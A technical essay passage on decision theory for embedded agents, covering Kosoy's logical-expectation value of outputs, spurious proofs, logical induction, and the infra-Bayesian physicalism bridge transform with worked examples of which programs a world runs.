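
To get from sentences to expected outcomes, Kosoy writes the outcome U as a binary fraction between 0 and 1 and adds up its digits:

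E_D(U) = Σ_k 2^−k · P_D(the k-th digit of U is 1).

The more natural method, adding up each possible value times its probability, fails. The sentence "U = x" has probability 1/2 whenever it has more than D symbols, and this is the case for infinitely many fractions x.

### The value of an output

Kosoy defines the value of an output a as the expected outcome given that A returns a, at the greatest depth that doesn't yet refute this:

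V(a) = E_D(a)(U | A() = a),

where D(a) is the largest D for which P_D(A() = a) is above zero. If no depth ever refutes the sentence, V(a) is the limit as D increases.

In the calling world, dividing the payments by 16 puts them between 0 and 1, so 10 becomes 0.1010 in binary and 5 becomes 0.0101. Suppose that deriving the payments from the code takes fewer than 1,000 symbols and that refuting "A() = 0" takes 5,000. The table converts the expected outcomes back to payments.

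| Depth D | Expected payment given A() = 1 | Expected payment given A() = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5 |
| 4,999 | 10 | 5 |
| 5,000 and above | 10 | undefined |

At depth 10 every digit is still a coin toss, so the expected payment is 8. By depth 1,000 the payments are known but A's output isn't. Output 0 gets a value of 5, taken from depth 4,999, just before the refutation, and output 1 gets a value of 10, taken from the limit, and both values are correct.

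Slepnev's search needed a limit on proof length, but nothing in the world program determined it. Here the difficulty of predicting A sets the limit. A commenter asked whether stopping just short of a proof of the agent's action has desirable properties in general. Kosoy answered that it gives the right answer in simple examples like this one, where the consequences of each output have short proofs and the output itself doesn't. Spurious proofs remain a danger if they are shorter than the genuine ones. Two proofs that the same output leads to different payments together prove that the agent doesn't return that output, so the value of a rejected output depends on which proof comes first.

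The definition can also create false dependence by comparing outputs at different depths. Suppose a world is worth 10 if a certain bit is 1 and 5 if it is 0. The bit has no connection to A, takes far longer to compute than A's output, and is in fact 1. A returns 1, so V(1) is a limit that takes the bit into account and equals 10. V(0) comes from a depth at which the bit could still be either, so it is about 7.5. The measured dependence is therefore about 2.5, even though the output changes nothing. If the bit had been 0, V(1) would have been 5 and V(0) about 7.5, and A would have appeared to choose the worse output. Using the smaller of the two depths for both outputs would remove this error, but Kosoy's definition doesn't do so.

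### Whether the probabilities settle

Commenters on Kosoy's post disagreed about whether P_D(s) approaches a limit when neither s nor its negation has a proof. One considered trios of sentences of the form X, Y and "Y implies X". The commenter argued that, however large D is, a new trio can raise the probability of X from 0.5 to 0.57 again, because there is always another Y that hasn't yet appeared in a contradiction. Kosoy replied that if no axiom constrains X, then X and its negation are in approximately the same position at every depth, so the probability should approach 1/2.

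The trio offers some support to both sides, neither of which had a proof. "Y implies X" is false only if Y is true and X is false, which rules out three more of the seven labellings. X is true in two of the remaining four, so its probability returns to 0.5. A new Y therefore shifts the probability of X only until D is large enough to include every contradiction among the three sentences. But these contradictions have different lengths and new sentences keep arriving, so the shifts might never stop.

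Kosoy thought this didn't matter as long as the outcome is computable, because each of its digits then has a proof at some depth. A commenter still suggested a scheme meant to guarantee convergence. It goes through the sentences in order of length, accepts each one or its negation by a coin toss, and repairs any contradiction by reversing the latest sentence involved. But the repair can go on forever, because the accepted sentences may have a short contradiction with the new sentence and another with its negation, while the proof that they already contradict each other is too long to have been found.

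Slepnev describes the same dead end in *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, about a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The participants considered going back and adjusting the earlier probabilities, but dropped the idea because the probabilities might then oscillate.

Will Sawin proved at a workshop there that even a scheme that converges must get something wrong. If its probabilities approach 1 for all true statements of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", they approach 0 for some true statements of the more complicated form "for every n there is an m such that…".

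### An ideal universe and a physical one

The innate model, Kosoy's rough description of the agent's hardware, originally applied to the universe in which the agent lived. An early violation of it left the agent with no reason to trust its own mind. Kosoy's second formula, from March 2014, applies the model to a separate, imaginary universe. If p is the world program that generates the physical universe, the value of installing code q in the agent is

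I(q) = E_T[ E_p[ E_L( U(Y_p) | Q(X_T) = q ) ] | N ].

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| X_T | the ideal universe that program T generates, where nothing can damage the agent's hardware |
| N | the rules of that hardware, which restrict T to programs that obey them |
| Q(X_T) = q | the statement that the ideal machine's code is q |
| Y_p | the physical universe that p generates |
| U(Y_p) | how good the physical universe is, from 0 to 1 |
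| E_L | the logical expectation, given the statement about the code |

T represents the process that produces the agent's code, such as a programmer who doesn't fully know how they make decisions. T's weight comes from the universal prior conditioned on N. The weight of p comes from the unconditioned universal prior, so worlds in which the agent doesn't exist keep their full weight. This change removes the cause of the earlier version's trouble with counterfactual mugging when the agent was absent from the world with the reward.

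Nothing physical connects the two universes, so the choice of q can affect the estimate of U only through E_L. Kosoy bases E_L on an idea that Slepnev and Paul Christiano developed at the workshop. The idea is to draw random bit strings and keep the ones that encode valid proofs, so that a proof of n bits has weight 2^−n. For each binary digit of U, some proofs show that "the ideal machine's code is q" implies a 1, and others may show that it implies a 0. The probability of a 1 is the weight of the proofs for 1 divided by the total weight of the proofs for 1 and for 0.

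Slepnev used shares because all the relevant proofs may be long in a complicated problem. If the code is q, only one value of each digit has proofs, and its share is 1. If the code isn't q, both values have proofs, and the value with the shorter proofs gets the larger share. A genuine proof of 100 bits outweighs a spurious one of 120 bits by about a million to one. But if a long calculation makes the genuine proof 150 bits long, the spurious one outweighs it by about a billion to one.

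The formula doesn't assign the agent a location in Y. Suppose T is a simplified account of how a programmer chooses code, and p describes a physical world in which a similar programmer sets up a real computer. If a short proof shows that the two programmers make the same choice, then q being in the ideal machine implies that q is in the real one. If somebody later drops an anvil on the real computer, the ideal machine keeps running, but U only evaluates Y, so the damage counts as one possible consequence of installing q. The formula also doesn't require deciding whether a copy with a few faulty bits in its memory is still the agent. The copy matters to the extent that its behaviour is logically correlated with the code in X.

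The dependence here is on which code somebody installs, whereas the earlier definition of V(a) concerned what a known program returns. The two differ in the calling world, for example. Its program already contains A's text, so installing other code in the ideal machine normally doesn't change its payment.

The utility function has to evaluate every possible Y, so defining it still requires some of the work of finding things in Y. Kosoy's example is an agent that wants as many gliders (small moving patterns in Conway's Game of Life) as possible. A fixed decoder reads any Y as the history of a grid of cells. The utility function counts gliders among the cells that obey the rules of Life and scores the other cells separately, for example as zero. Someone still has to supply the decoder, but the choice has only a weak effect, because if a world program runs Life in a different format, another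 program can translate its history into the decoder's format using a fixed number of extra bits.

### True beliefs, false dependence

Fallenstein's worry about spurious proofs also applies to probabilities. The agent that returned 2 and received 5, when returning 1 would have given it 1,000, held only true beliefs about what each output implied. A probability function can therefore be certain only of true statements and still lead an agent to choose a worse output.

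Giving truths higher probability doesn't make a function better at measuring dependence. Suppose the agent doesn't return 1, and a function gives every truth probability 1 and every falsehood probability 0. It then gives probability 1 both to "if the agent returns 1, the payment is 1" and to "if the agent returns 1, the payment is a million", because any implication with a false premise is true. Conditioning on "the agent returns 1" is undefined, because that statement has probability 0. A good function must handle false premises sensibly, and we can't test this by checking whether it gives truths high probability.

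Correlation can also look like dependence. Suppose two world programs have equal weight. In one, the climate is mild and programmers tend to install code 1. In the other, it is harsh and they tend to install code 0. The payment is 10 in the mild world and 5 in the harsh one, whatever the code. If every programmer follows the tendency and we update the worlds' weights on the installed code, code 1 seems to be worth 10 and code 0 only 5. Kosoy rejected this conditioning for roughly the reasons people reject evidential decision theory. Both formulas leave the worlds' weights unchanged and condition only inside each world, so both codes are worth 7.5.

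The error can still occur inside a single world program. Suppose the payment is 5 if an unsettled mathematical statement F is true and 10 if it is false. A's deliberations also happen to rely on F, so a reasoner expects A to return 1 with probability 0.9 if F is true and 0.1 if it is false. With even odds on F, the expected payment is 5.5 given A() = 1 and 9.5 given A() = 0. If we replace F with a predictor that is right 90% of the time, and the payment is 5 when it predicts 1 and 10 when it predicts 0, the expected payments are again 5.5 and 9.5. An evidential reasoner therefore treats the two worlds alike. Anyone who thinks that only the predictor makes the payment depend on A needs information that these conditional probabilities don't contain.

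Conditioning is also unstable when the agent is almost certain not to take an action. Suppose A returns 0 with probability one in a million. Adding half a millionth to the joint probability that A returns 0 and the world pays 10 then raises the conditional probability of that payment, given that A returns 0, by 0.5. Kosoy's first definition is prone to this problem because it evaluates a rejected output at the last depth before that output is refuted, where few labellings may be left.

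One remedy is to give each output a bonus of −c · ln P(A() = a), where c is a small constant. With c = 0.01, an output with probability one in a million gets a bonus of about 0.14. If an output's probability is below e^−100, its bonus exceeds 1, which is more than any difference in outcome, so the agent takes that output. This is a gradual version of playing chicken, and it is no more useful than the original for locating a program that lacks the rule.

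Under a universal prior, small errors in these estimates can have large effects. With provable dependence, a world unconnected to the agent adds exactly the same amount to the value of every output, so its weight doesn't matter. With estimates, these amounts may be only approximately equal. Suppose such a world has 2^100 times the weight of the physical world, and its estimated values for two outputs differ by 2^−90. That difference then counts for 1,024 times as much as the largest possible difference in the physical world.

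Dependence measured this way also changes as the reasoner learns more. Slepnev's workshop discussion started with a version of counterfactual mugging that replaces the coin with a digit of π. An agent that can't calculate the digit should agree to pay, while one that finds the digit as obvious as 1 = 1 should refuse. But if the first agent had to write the second, it would write one that pays.

Slepnev's solution is to draw random proofs from several sets of axioms, some of them false. One set might add "the billionth digit of π is even" to Peano arithmetic, and another might add that it is odd. The agent uses the resulting probabilities to choose which program to run next. That program can still calculate the digit for a straightforward bet on it, but it pays in the mugging. This preserves the dependence after the calculation, although somebody has to choose the false axioms and their weights.

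### What logical induction supplies

Logical induction replaces random labels with a market. The price P_n(φ) is the reasoner's probability for the sentence φ on day n, and a share in φ is worth $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A slow process publishes theorems as the days pass. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trading strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists.

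A logical inductor's probabilities approach a logically consistent limit, which settles the convergence dispute for anyone who adopts this kind of probability. They also reflect patterns long before a proof is available. If the far digits of π are hard to predict, a logical inductor learns to give "the n-th digit is a 7" a probability of about 10%. Fallenstein's probability is 50% whenever the sentence has more than D symbols, so the probabilities of the ten possible digits then add up to 5. Levine applies a logical inductor's probabilities to the claim that an opposing program will cooperate, and an agent could assign a probability to the claim that a predictor's box is full in the same way.

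The market is much less useful for outputs that A doesn't return. The probability of a payment of 10 given A() = 0 is the price of "A returns 0 and the world pays 10" divided by the price of "A returns 0". If A returns 1, both shares end up worthless, so no final payment shows that the ratio was wrong. Someone also has to choose the day on which to read the prices. Prices read too early don't yet reflect what follows from each output, while prices read too late already reflect which output A returns.

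Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is inefficient and doesn't choose what to think about. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and the bounds on how long that takes are poor, whereas an agent may face a given decision only once.

An agent could create evidence about actions it would otherwise reject by occasionally acting at random. *Logical counterfactuals and differential privacy*, a 2018 post, explains why this fails when the agent can simulate its Newcomb predictor. As in Slepnev's reply about random choices, one-boxing at random is unrelated to the prediction, so the agent learns to take both boxes. The post proposes exploration that the predictor can foresee and builds counterfactuals from a logical inductor. Its author later added a warning that the post has major flaws.

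### Conditioning on one's own action

The embedded agent described by Meulemans and colleagues (2025) still predicts the consequences of an action by conditioning its mixture of universes on that action, which changes the universes' weights. They contrast this with a causal version that updates the weights on percepts but not on actions. In the climate example, conditioning on the action gives the two codes values of 10 and 5, while the causal version gives both 7.5. The mixture represents uncertainty about which universe is real, so it leaves open how to treat a statement like F, whose truth is unsettled within a single universe.

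Philosophers call a conditional with an impossible premise, such as "if 7 were even", a counterpossible. A conditional that begins "if A returned 0" is a counterpossible when A provably returns 1. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that functional decision theory, a relative of UDT, needs an account of such conditionals, and that even its proponents admit they don't have a satisfactory one.

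There may be no single correct account of counterfactuals. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* compares the search for one to the early development of probability theory, which would have gone astray if people had insisted on finding the objectively correct beliefs for every situation. It was more useful to treat beliefs as subjective and work out what makes them coherent. If counterfactuals are subjective in the same way, two reasonable agents could disagree about whether a world's outcome depends on A without either being mistaken. Dependence would then be relative to whoever is judging it, as well as to the agent program and the world program.

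A commenter on *Anthony DiGiovanni's Shortform* still sees an advantage in starting from the program. An AI that knows its source code S could define the consequences of doing X as whatever follows logically from "S outputs X". The commenter can't see how to give a similar definition in physical terms, because even a superintelligence couldn't know every physical detail of itself. But the definition doesn't apply to people, who don't know their own source code. Kosoy's formula allows for this by averaging over the programs T that might have produced the decision.

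## The bridge transform and the programs a physical hypothesis runs

Provable dependence and its probabilistic relatives test whether an outcome, such as a payment, changes with the agent's output. Kosoy and Appel instead test whether anything in the physical history would change with a program's output, and if it would, they count the world as running that program. An agent that knows its own source code can apply this test to itself, so it needs no address or bridge rule.

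The central operation of infra-Bayesian physicalism is the bridge transform, which turns beliefs about programs and physics into beliefs about which programs physics runs. A program is realized if the physical state leaves only one possible output for it. *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* illustrates this with the calculation 7 × 9. A world realizes the calculation if somebody enters it into a working calculator, works it out mentally or arranges 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid. The calculation is unrealized only if nothing in the world's history depends on the answer.

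The grid shows how broad this notion of running is, because it performs no multiplication and can't be mapped onto the steps of a multiplication algorithm.

### Beliefs about programs and physics together

The theory starts from two sets. The first, Γ, contains every combination of results for the programs under consideration. If there are two programs and each returns 0 or 1, Γ has four elements: 00, 01, 10 and 11. Only one is correct, but an agent needs all four until it works out which one. Each element of Γ also assigns a result to programs that never halt. Kosoy told Filan that this does no harm, since the agent will never see evidence for or against such a result.

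The second set, Φ, contains the possible physical states. A "state" here is a complete history of the universe. Each hypothesis can describe histories in its own terms, for example as histories of a cellular automaton or of quantum fields.

A hypothesis is a belief about both sets at once. Suppose a computer is running a program. You don't know what the result will be or what number will appear on the screen, but you know that the two will match. The bridge transform uses links like this between mathematical and physical uncertainty.

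Each of these beliefs is a set of probability distributions. In decision theory, a closed convex set of distributions that represents a belief is called a credal set (a convex set contains every mixture of its members). *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) traces the term to Levi. An agent with such a belief compares actions by their worst expected result across the set.

Kosoy and Appel had already used this idea to build infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses can't describe the whole world. Suppose an agent has good hypotheses about the even-numbered bits of a sequence and no idea about the odd-numbered ones. Kosoy warns that if the agent treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses but they follow some other pattern, it may fail to learn the even bits too. A set of distributions can describe the even bits without assuming anything about the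 odd ones.

The bridge transform uses sets of contributions, which are slightly more general than probability distributions. A contribution assigns non-negative weights that add up to at most 1, so a probability distribution is a contribution whose weights add up to exactly 1. A hypothesis Θ is a closed convex set of contributions on pairs (γ, φ), where γ is an element of Γ and φ is a physical state. If Θ contains a contribution, it also contains every contribution with smaller weights.

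### The definition

The transform adds a third item to each pair, a set α of elements of Γ. These elements are the combinations of results that the physical state leaves open. If every element of α gives the same result for a program, α realizes that program. If 7 × 9 is 16 in one element of α and 42 in another, α does not realize that calculation. A state can also narrow down a result without settling it, for example by leaving open three of a program's ten possible outputs.

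The transform of Θ, written Br(Θ), is a set of contributions ω on triples (γ, α, φ). A contribution ω belongs to it if it meets two conditions:

1. Wherever ω has positive weight, γ is an element of α.
2. For every map s from Γ to Γ, pr(χ((s × id) ω)) is in Θ.

The first condition means that the physical state can't exclude the correct results. The second is easier to read from the inside out. The operation s × id replaces γ with s(γ) in every triple and leaves α and φ alone. Then χ deletes the weight of any triple in which s(γ) is not an element of α. Finally, pr drops α and adds up the weights of triples that now have the same γ and φ. The hypothesis must allow the resulting contribution.

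The substitution tests whether α lists what the state leaves open. If the state is compatible with a different result, replacing the correct result with that one while keeping the same state should give something the hypothesis permits.

### One program and a lamp

Suppose there is only one program, which returns 0 or 1, and the physical state is the colour of a lamp.

| Program's output | Probability of green | Probability of red |
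|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The hypothesis leaves the output completely open. The program is unrealized in the triples where α is {0, 1}. The map that sends everything to 1 turns the weight on such triples with a green lamp into weight on "output 1, green", which can't exceed 0.2. The map that sends everything to 0 gives a limit of 0.7. Both limits apply, so the green weight is at most 0.2. For red, the limits are 0.3 and 0.8, so the weight is at most 0.3. The total unrealized weight is therefore at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, which is the overlap of the two distributions.

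If the output is in fact 0, the following contribution reaches that limit.

| Output | Outputs left open | Lamp | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | green | 0.2 |
| 0 | 0 and 1 | red | 0.3 |
| 0 | 0 only | green | 0.5 |

Without any substitution, the rows give green 0.7 and red 0.3, as required for output 0. If we replace 0 with 1, the last row disappears and the others give green 0.2 and red 0.3, which is within the limits for output 1. The two remaining maps give the same results, so all four pass.

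The overlap ranges from 0, when the two distributions have no state in common and the program is certainly running, to 1, when they are identical and the program might not be running at all. The transform gives only an upper limit on the probability that a program isn't running, so it never guarantees that the program isn't running.

Only the two constant maps matter in this example. The requirement that all maps pass is open to doubt, and *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes it as concise but not fully principled. When Γ lists the outputs of many programs, a map can make one program's new output depend on another program's old output, which has no obvious meaning. The paper mostly needs maps that can carry any element of Γ to any other, so its results might still hold under a different definition.

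The number of maps also grows quickly. With ten programs that each output one bit, Γ has 1,024 elements, and the number of maps from Γ to itself has 3,083 digits. The condition is still finite as long as both sets are finite.

### Certainty counts as running

An example shows why the theory needs sets. A lamp is green whatever the program returns, so the world contains no evidence that it runs the program. The table shows how the transform's result depends on what the agent believes about the program's output.

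| Belief about the output | Greatest probability that the program is unrealized |
|---|---|
| completely open | 1 |
| 50% for each output | 0.5 |
| 90% for one output, 10% for the other | 0.1 |
| certain | 0 |

Only the first row gives the right answer. The maps move all the unrealized weight onto a single output, and a belief of 10% in that output allows at most 0.1. The result is even worse when the contributions add up to exactly 1. Let u be the weight with both outputs open, a the weight with only output 0 open, and b the weight with only output 1 open. If p is the probability of output 0, the constant maps require u + a ≤ p and u + b ≤ 1 − p. Adding these gives 2u + a + b ≤ 1. If u + a + b is 1, u must be 0, so the program always counts as running.

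An agent that is certain that 2 + 2 is 4 therefore has to conclude that every world computes 2 + 2, because the agent has already excluded every other answer and the state leaves only one possible. This is harmless for 2 + 2, but an agent that has worked out its own output would conclude that every world runs it, including the counting world. Kosoy solves this by leaving the results of computations completely open at the start. To see what would follow from a particular result, the agent keeps only the contributions that give zero weight to every other result.

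### Mixing hypotheses

Suppose that under one hypothesis the lamp is green if the program returns 0 and red if it returns 1, while under another the colours are reversed. Under either hypothesis, the lamp's colour determines the program's output, so the program is certainly realized.

Mixing the two hypotheses equally before applying the transform gives green and red a probability of 0.5 each, whatever the program returns. The overlap is then 1, and a program that runs under both hypotheses may not run at all under the mixture. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the overlap is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the mixture loses only part of the evidence.

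This happens because the state no longer records which hypothesis is true. If we add a label for the hypothesis to the state, "first rule, green" occurs only with output 0 and "second rule, green" only with output 1, so the overlap is 0 again. Applying the transform to each hypothesis before mixing also solves the problem. *non monotonic infra bayesian physicalism* proves that any finite mixture of coherent beliefs about which programs run is also coherent. This matters for an agent with a universal prior, because its prior is one large mixture.

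A secret key has the same effect as an unknown rule. Suppose a computer uses a random coin toss to decide whether to flip a program's output bit, then stores the result. The stored bit alone carries no information about the output, but the stored bit and the coin toss together determine it. States are complete histories, so they include the toss even if someone later destroys the record of it. The same is true of jessicata's encrypted mind, as long as its history includes the choice of the key. The bridge transform doesn't depend on how hard it is to extract the output, so it doesn't require a fast map.

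### Finding the agent

The agent's source code is a program G that takes a history h of observations and actions and returns the next action. The agent can always obtain this code by quining, a technique that lets any program reconstruct its own text. The world runs the agent on h if every element of α gives the same action for G on input h.

In Kosoy's example, an agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent imagines G raising its left hand when given a red room as input, then imagines G raising its right hand on the same input. If the physical world differs between the two cases, the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see a red room. The agent can run this test without identifying which part of the world is its camera.

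This also determines which hypotheses matter to the agent. If it has seen a red room, it can more or less ignore any world that doesn't run G with a red room as input, because nothing there depends on what G does with that input. The formal theory does this without updating. The agent chooses a complete policy in advance, and hypotheses in which the policy makes no difference don't affect the comparison between policies, as in UDT.

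The number of copies has no meaning in this theory. A hypothesis may run G on both a red room and a green room, which one could call two copies, but it can't run G twice on the same history. Kosoy defends this by arguing from cases, seeing no general way to decide what counts as a separate copy. Two servers in different rooms seem to be two copies of an AI, and perhaps two servers side by side are too, but it is unclear whether the same is true of one computer that calculates every byte twice in case a cosmic ray causes an error. Christiano's address-based rule, by contrast, does count copies.

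For the prior, Kosoy suggests a version of Solomonoff's construction in which the programs can consult an oracle and the agent leaves the oracle's answers open. The agent starts with every possible link between programs and physics, and evidence favours some links over others. As with ordinary agents, whether the resulting policy is computable depends on the prior. A full universal prior makes it uncomputable, while a prior with limits on computing time makes it computable but still requires a very large amount of computation.

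A Cartesian agent might also discover physicalism as one hypothesis among many. AIXI can't, because the hypothesis has to refer to the agent's source code, and AIXI is uncomputable and so has no finite source code. Kosoy notes that this obstacle disappears if AIXI has access to a computer with a halting oracle, since a short program on that computer can implement AIXI.

### Caring about programs

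Kosoy and Appel's agents judge a world by which programs it runs and what those programs return. A selfish agent might want the world to run G on a history in which the agent takes a pleasant bath. A less selfish one might want the world to run programs that represent other people, or a whole society, in good circumstances.

An agent that wants paperclips needs a model of physics in which "paperclip" has a definition, and it wants the world to run versions of that model with many paperclips. A simulated paperclip is therefore as good to it as any other. The agent also can't prefer classical computers simulating a quantum world to quantum computers simulating a classical world if the same programs run in both.

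Kosoy accepts this because an agent that cared about physical objects directly would again need a bridge rule, this time to find those objects among the quarks or fields of each hypothesis. UDT had the same difficulty when its utility function had to pick out the agent's own experiences. Kosoy's approach uses the agent's own source code instead of such a rule. It requires accepting computationalism, the view that only the computation matters and not what carries it out. Many people would reject that view for paperclips, and even more readily for people.

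### Two definitions of what follows from a policy

To choose a policy π, the agent must decide which pairs (γ, α) are consistent with following it. The obvious definition of consistency keeps the pairs in which G's output agrees with π on every history. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* calls these the naive counterfactuals.

Kosoy says that under this definition an agent can never trust its memory enough to learn. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. An experiment gives the readings 1 and 1 in the first world, and 2 and 2 in the second. After two readings of 1, the agent can open a door, for a loss of 0, or keep it shut, for a loss of 1. But in the second world, somebody starts a copy of the agent with a false memory of two 1s, and if that copy opens its door, the loss is 10.

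| Policy after two readings of 1 | Naive expected cost |
|---|---|
| Open the door | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Keep it shut | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 |

The agent keeps the door shut in the first world, even though its memory there is accurate. A stranger in a world the agent has ruled out can make the experiment useless.

The other definition, the fair counterfactuals, requires G to agree with π only on histories that α witnesses. Roughly, α witnesses a history if the world runs G at every earlier stage of it and each remembered action is the one G returned. In the example, the second world never ran the agent after a single reading of 1, so α does not witness the copy's history. The agent therefore treats the copy's behaviour as an outside event and assumes the worst about it. The loss of 10 then counts against both policies. Opening the door gives a loss of 5 and keeping it shut gives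 5.5, so the agent opens it.

Continuity here is logical and doesn't depend on the agent's body. An agent that sleeps or is anaesthetised still has a continuous history if its next observation follows on from the last one. Kosoy and Appel add a similar condition for agents that use a computer to run experiments. Such an agent takes responsibility only for histories in which the computer has reported true results, since otherwise a possible fault in the computer would be as damaging as a false memory.

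The copy in the second world runs the agent's code, so a policy of opening the door leads to the loss of 10 there. An agent that follows Dai's original theory would take this loss into account, but the fair definition leaves it out. The protection that the fair definition gives is also incomplete. If someone runs the copy on a first reading of 1, lets it respond, and then gives it a second reading of 1, the copy has a continuous history, and the fair calculation becomes the same as the naive one.

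In counterfactual mugging, the two definitions can agree. If the predictor's request comes immediately after events that really happened to the agent, predicting its reply adds only one step to a real history, so the agent takes the prediction into account and pays. If the predictor instead invents a long conversation and computes only the agent's final reply, the history has gaps and the agent has no reason to pay.

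Kosoy and Appel did not prove any limits on how much their agents lose while learning. Kosoy expects the fair definition to allow at least simple limits. If an agent can run an experiment without loss and learn which kind of world it is in, it should do as well as if it had known from the start. This happens in the door example, where the naive definition fails.

### Recovering ordinary environments

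If the theory is sound, it should give the usual probabilities when an agent is separate from its environment. Suppose an agent sees a red room with probability 0.7 and a green room with probability 0.3, then raises its left or right hand. Its four policies are LL, LR, RL and RR, where the first letter is the hand it raises in the red room. The physical state records the room and the hand.

If the policy is LL, the state is "red, left" with probability 0.7 and "green, left" with probability 0.3. The state "red, left" is impossible under RL and RR, so α can contain only LL and LR. Under both policies, the agent raises its left hand in the red room, so this state realizes the agent on "red room". The policies differ in the green room, so the state doesn't have to realize the agent there. By the same reasoning, "green, left" realizes the agent on "green room" only.

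This choice of α satisfies the transform's second condition. If we replace LL with LR, the green part disappears and the red part keeps its weight of 0.7, which is the weight LR gives to "red, left". The other replacements also leave weights that the hypothesis allows. The probability that the agent is not realized is therefore at most 0.3 on "red room" and at most 0.7 on "green room", as in the Cartesian model.

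The argument extends to any finite number of steps. If the environment gives a history h probability P(h) under the agent's policy, the agent is unrealized on h with probability at most 1 − P(h), and the transform contains a contribution that reaches this limit. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The agent leaves its own policy completely open, and has at least two actions to choose from.
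- The physical state records every observation and action.
- The environment responds only to what the agent does, and not to what it would have done in other circumstances.

The last assumption fails if there is a predictor. If someone in the red room works out what the agent would do in the green room and writes down the answer, the state realizes the agent on both inputs. This departure from the Cartesian model is desirable for an agent that wants to take predictors into account.

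Quantum mechanics is a harder test because it gives probabilities for the results of each measurement but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't take place together. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* considers a toy agent with a memory tape in a quantum environment. The hypothesis uses the standard quantum probabilities for each measurement but doesn't specify the correlations between measurements. The paper then compares the transform's results with the textbook account, in which each observation has a single outcome and the other possibilities vanish.

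The transform doesn't exactly match the textbook probabilities. The paper gives counterexamples to the claim that the two always agree on how likely a history is to be unrealized, though agreement seems to return as the number of available actions grows. The paper does prove two bounds. If the textbook probability of an event is close to 0, the transform allows a probability close to 1 that the world doesn't run the agent on that event, and if the textbook probability is close to 1, the allowed probability is close to 0. So an agent that follows the theory should find that its observations have the usual statistics.

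The paper also finds that the world can run the agent on two incompatible histories at once. In 2022 Kosoy told Filan that there would be only one copy of everything, except in strange experiments that an agent performs on itself. The later results look more like the many-worlds interpretation, but with definite probabilities for sets of branches.

### The test worlds

The bridge transform needs a hypothesis that links programs to physics, which a world program alone doesn't supply. A hypothesis that contained only the program's one history would give the same state for every element of Γ. The transform would then not detect A, even in the calling world.

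One remedy is to include the world program p in Γ and use the hypothesis "the physical state is whatever p produces". The agent's uncertainty about physics then becomes uncertainty about what a program does, and mathematics provides the link to A. No one has to specify which screen shows which program's result, which would itself be a bridge rule. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a similar arrangement as putting beliefs about the world "inside quotation".

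An element of Γ is now an output for A paired with a history for p. The agent's mathematical knowledge excludes some of these pairs and gives no information about which of the rest is correct. In this simple case, the definition reduces to the rule that the world must run A if, among the remaining pairs, the history determines A's output.

The table assumes the agent knows how each world program works, that A and B agree, and that the formula gives the right sum, but has not worked out what any of them returns. The history includes the values of all variables.

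| World | What in the history varies with A's output | Must the world run A? |
|---|---|---|
| Calling | the final total and the payment | yes |
| Rewritten | B's final total and the payment | yes |
| Ignoring | the final total | yes |
| Predicting | the predicted bit and the payment | yes |
| Constant | nothing | no |
| Counting | nothing | no |

The counting world fails because it would print both a record in which A returns 1 and a forged record in which A returns 0, whatever A returned. The padded world and the hard drive next to a ticking clock also fail. Mapping criteria needed limits on the map's length or speed to exclude such cases, and those limits were hard to set. No such limit is needed here, because a map that does the agent's computation can't make the world itself depend on the result.

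The ignoring world passes only because the history includes the variable `total`. If the physical state were just the payment, it would be 7 in either case and the world wouldn't have to run A. So the result depends on how much detail the hypothesis includes, which seems right for a question about what happens in the world. This also lets the transform distinguish the ignoring world from the constant one, which provable dependence could not do.

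On the ordinary reading, running A means going through its steps. The predicting world doesn't do that, so on this reading the "yes" for that world is a spurious match. This doesn't matter to an agent that only wants to know what its output affects, but it might matter to one that cares about its own experience, for the reason Oesterheld gave in comparing two methods of sorting.

A finer choice of programs can help. For example, Γ could also include programs that return A's total after 1,000 additions, after 2,000, and so on. The history of the calling world settles all of these totals. A predictor that uses a shortcut settles the final answer but perhaps none of the intermediate totals, provided the agent knows no way to derive them from what the predictor did. But someone still has to decide which intermediate results make up the agent.

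These verdicts all depend on what the agent knows. If it doesn't know that A and B agree, the rewritten world's history doesn't determine A's output, and the agent fails to find its copy there. If it adds up the numbers and learns that A returns 1, every pair with output 0 disappears and all six worlds count as running A, including the counting world. The agent has to know how programs relate to one another without using what it knows about their results. Slepnev's limit on proof length required the same balance.

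The constant world is also hard to identify by observation. Suppose an agent sees a payment of 10 and wonders whether its world is the calling world or the constant one. Because A does return 1, both hypotheses predict the payment equally well, and they differ only in what would have happened if A had returned 0. If the agent sees only the payment, its belief about whether its world runs A depends entirely on the prior. A long series of results would be better evidence, because the prior gives less weight to worlds that store a large table of answers.

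## Whether the bridge transform can say that a program is not running

Kosoy and Appel's transform can show that a world must run a program, but it can never rule out that a world runs one. The "no" for the constant and counting worlds in the table of test worlds therefore means only that they need not run A.

The lamp with overlapping colours shows how this happens. Its program is unrealized with probability at most 0.5. We can take the contribution that reaches this limit when the output is 0 and change its first two rows so that they leave only output 0 open. The lamp keeps the right probabilities for each colour. If we now replace 0 with 1, every row disappears, so changing the rows can't break any limit. The program may therefore run with any probability from 0.5 to 1.

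The same argument works for every hypothesis Θ. Suppose a contribution belongs to Br(Θ), and we shrink some of its sets α while keeping the correct results γ inside them. When we substitute other results, χ deletes the weight wherever those results fall outside α, so it deletes at least as much as before. What is left is no larger than a contribution in Θ. Since Θ contains every contribution smaller than one of its members, the changed contribution also belongs to Br(Θ). If we shrink every α until it contains only γ, we get a contribution in which the world runs every program, which the transform always allows.

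### What a coarse description leaves out

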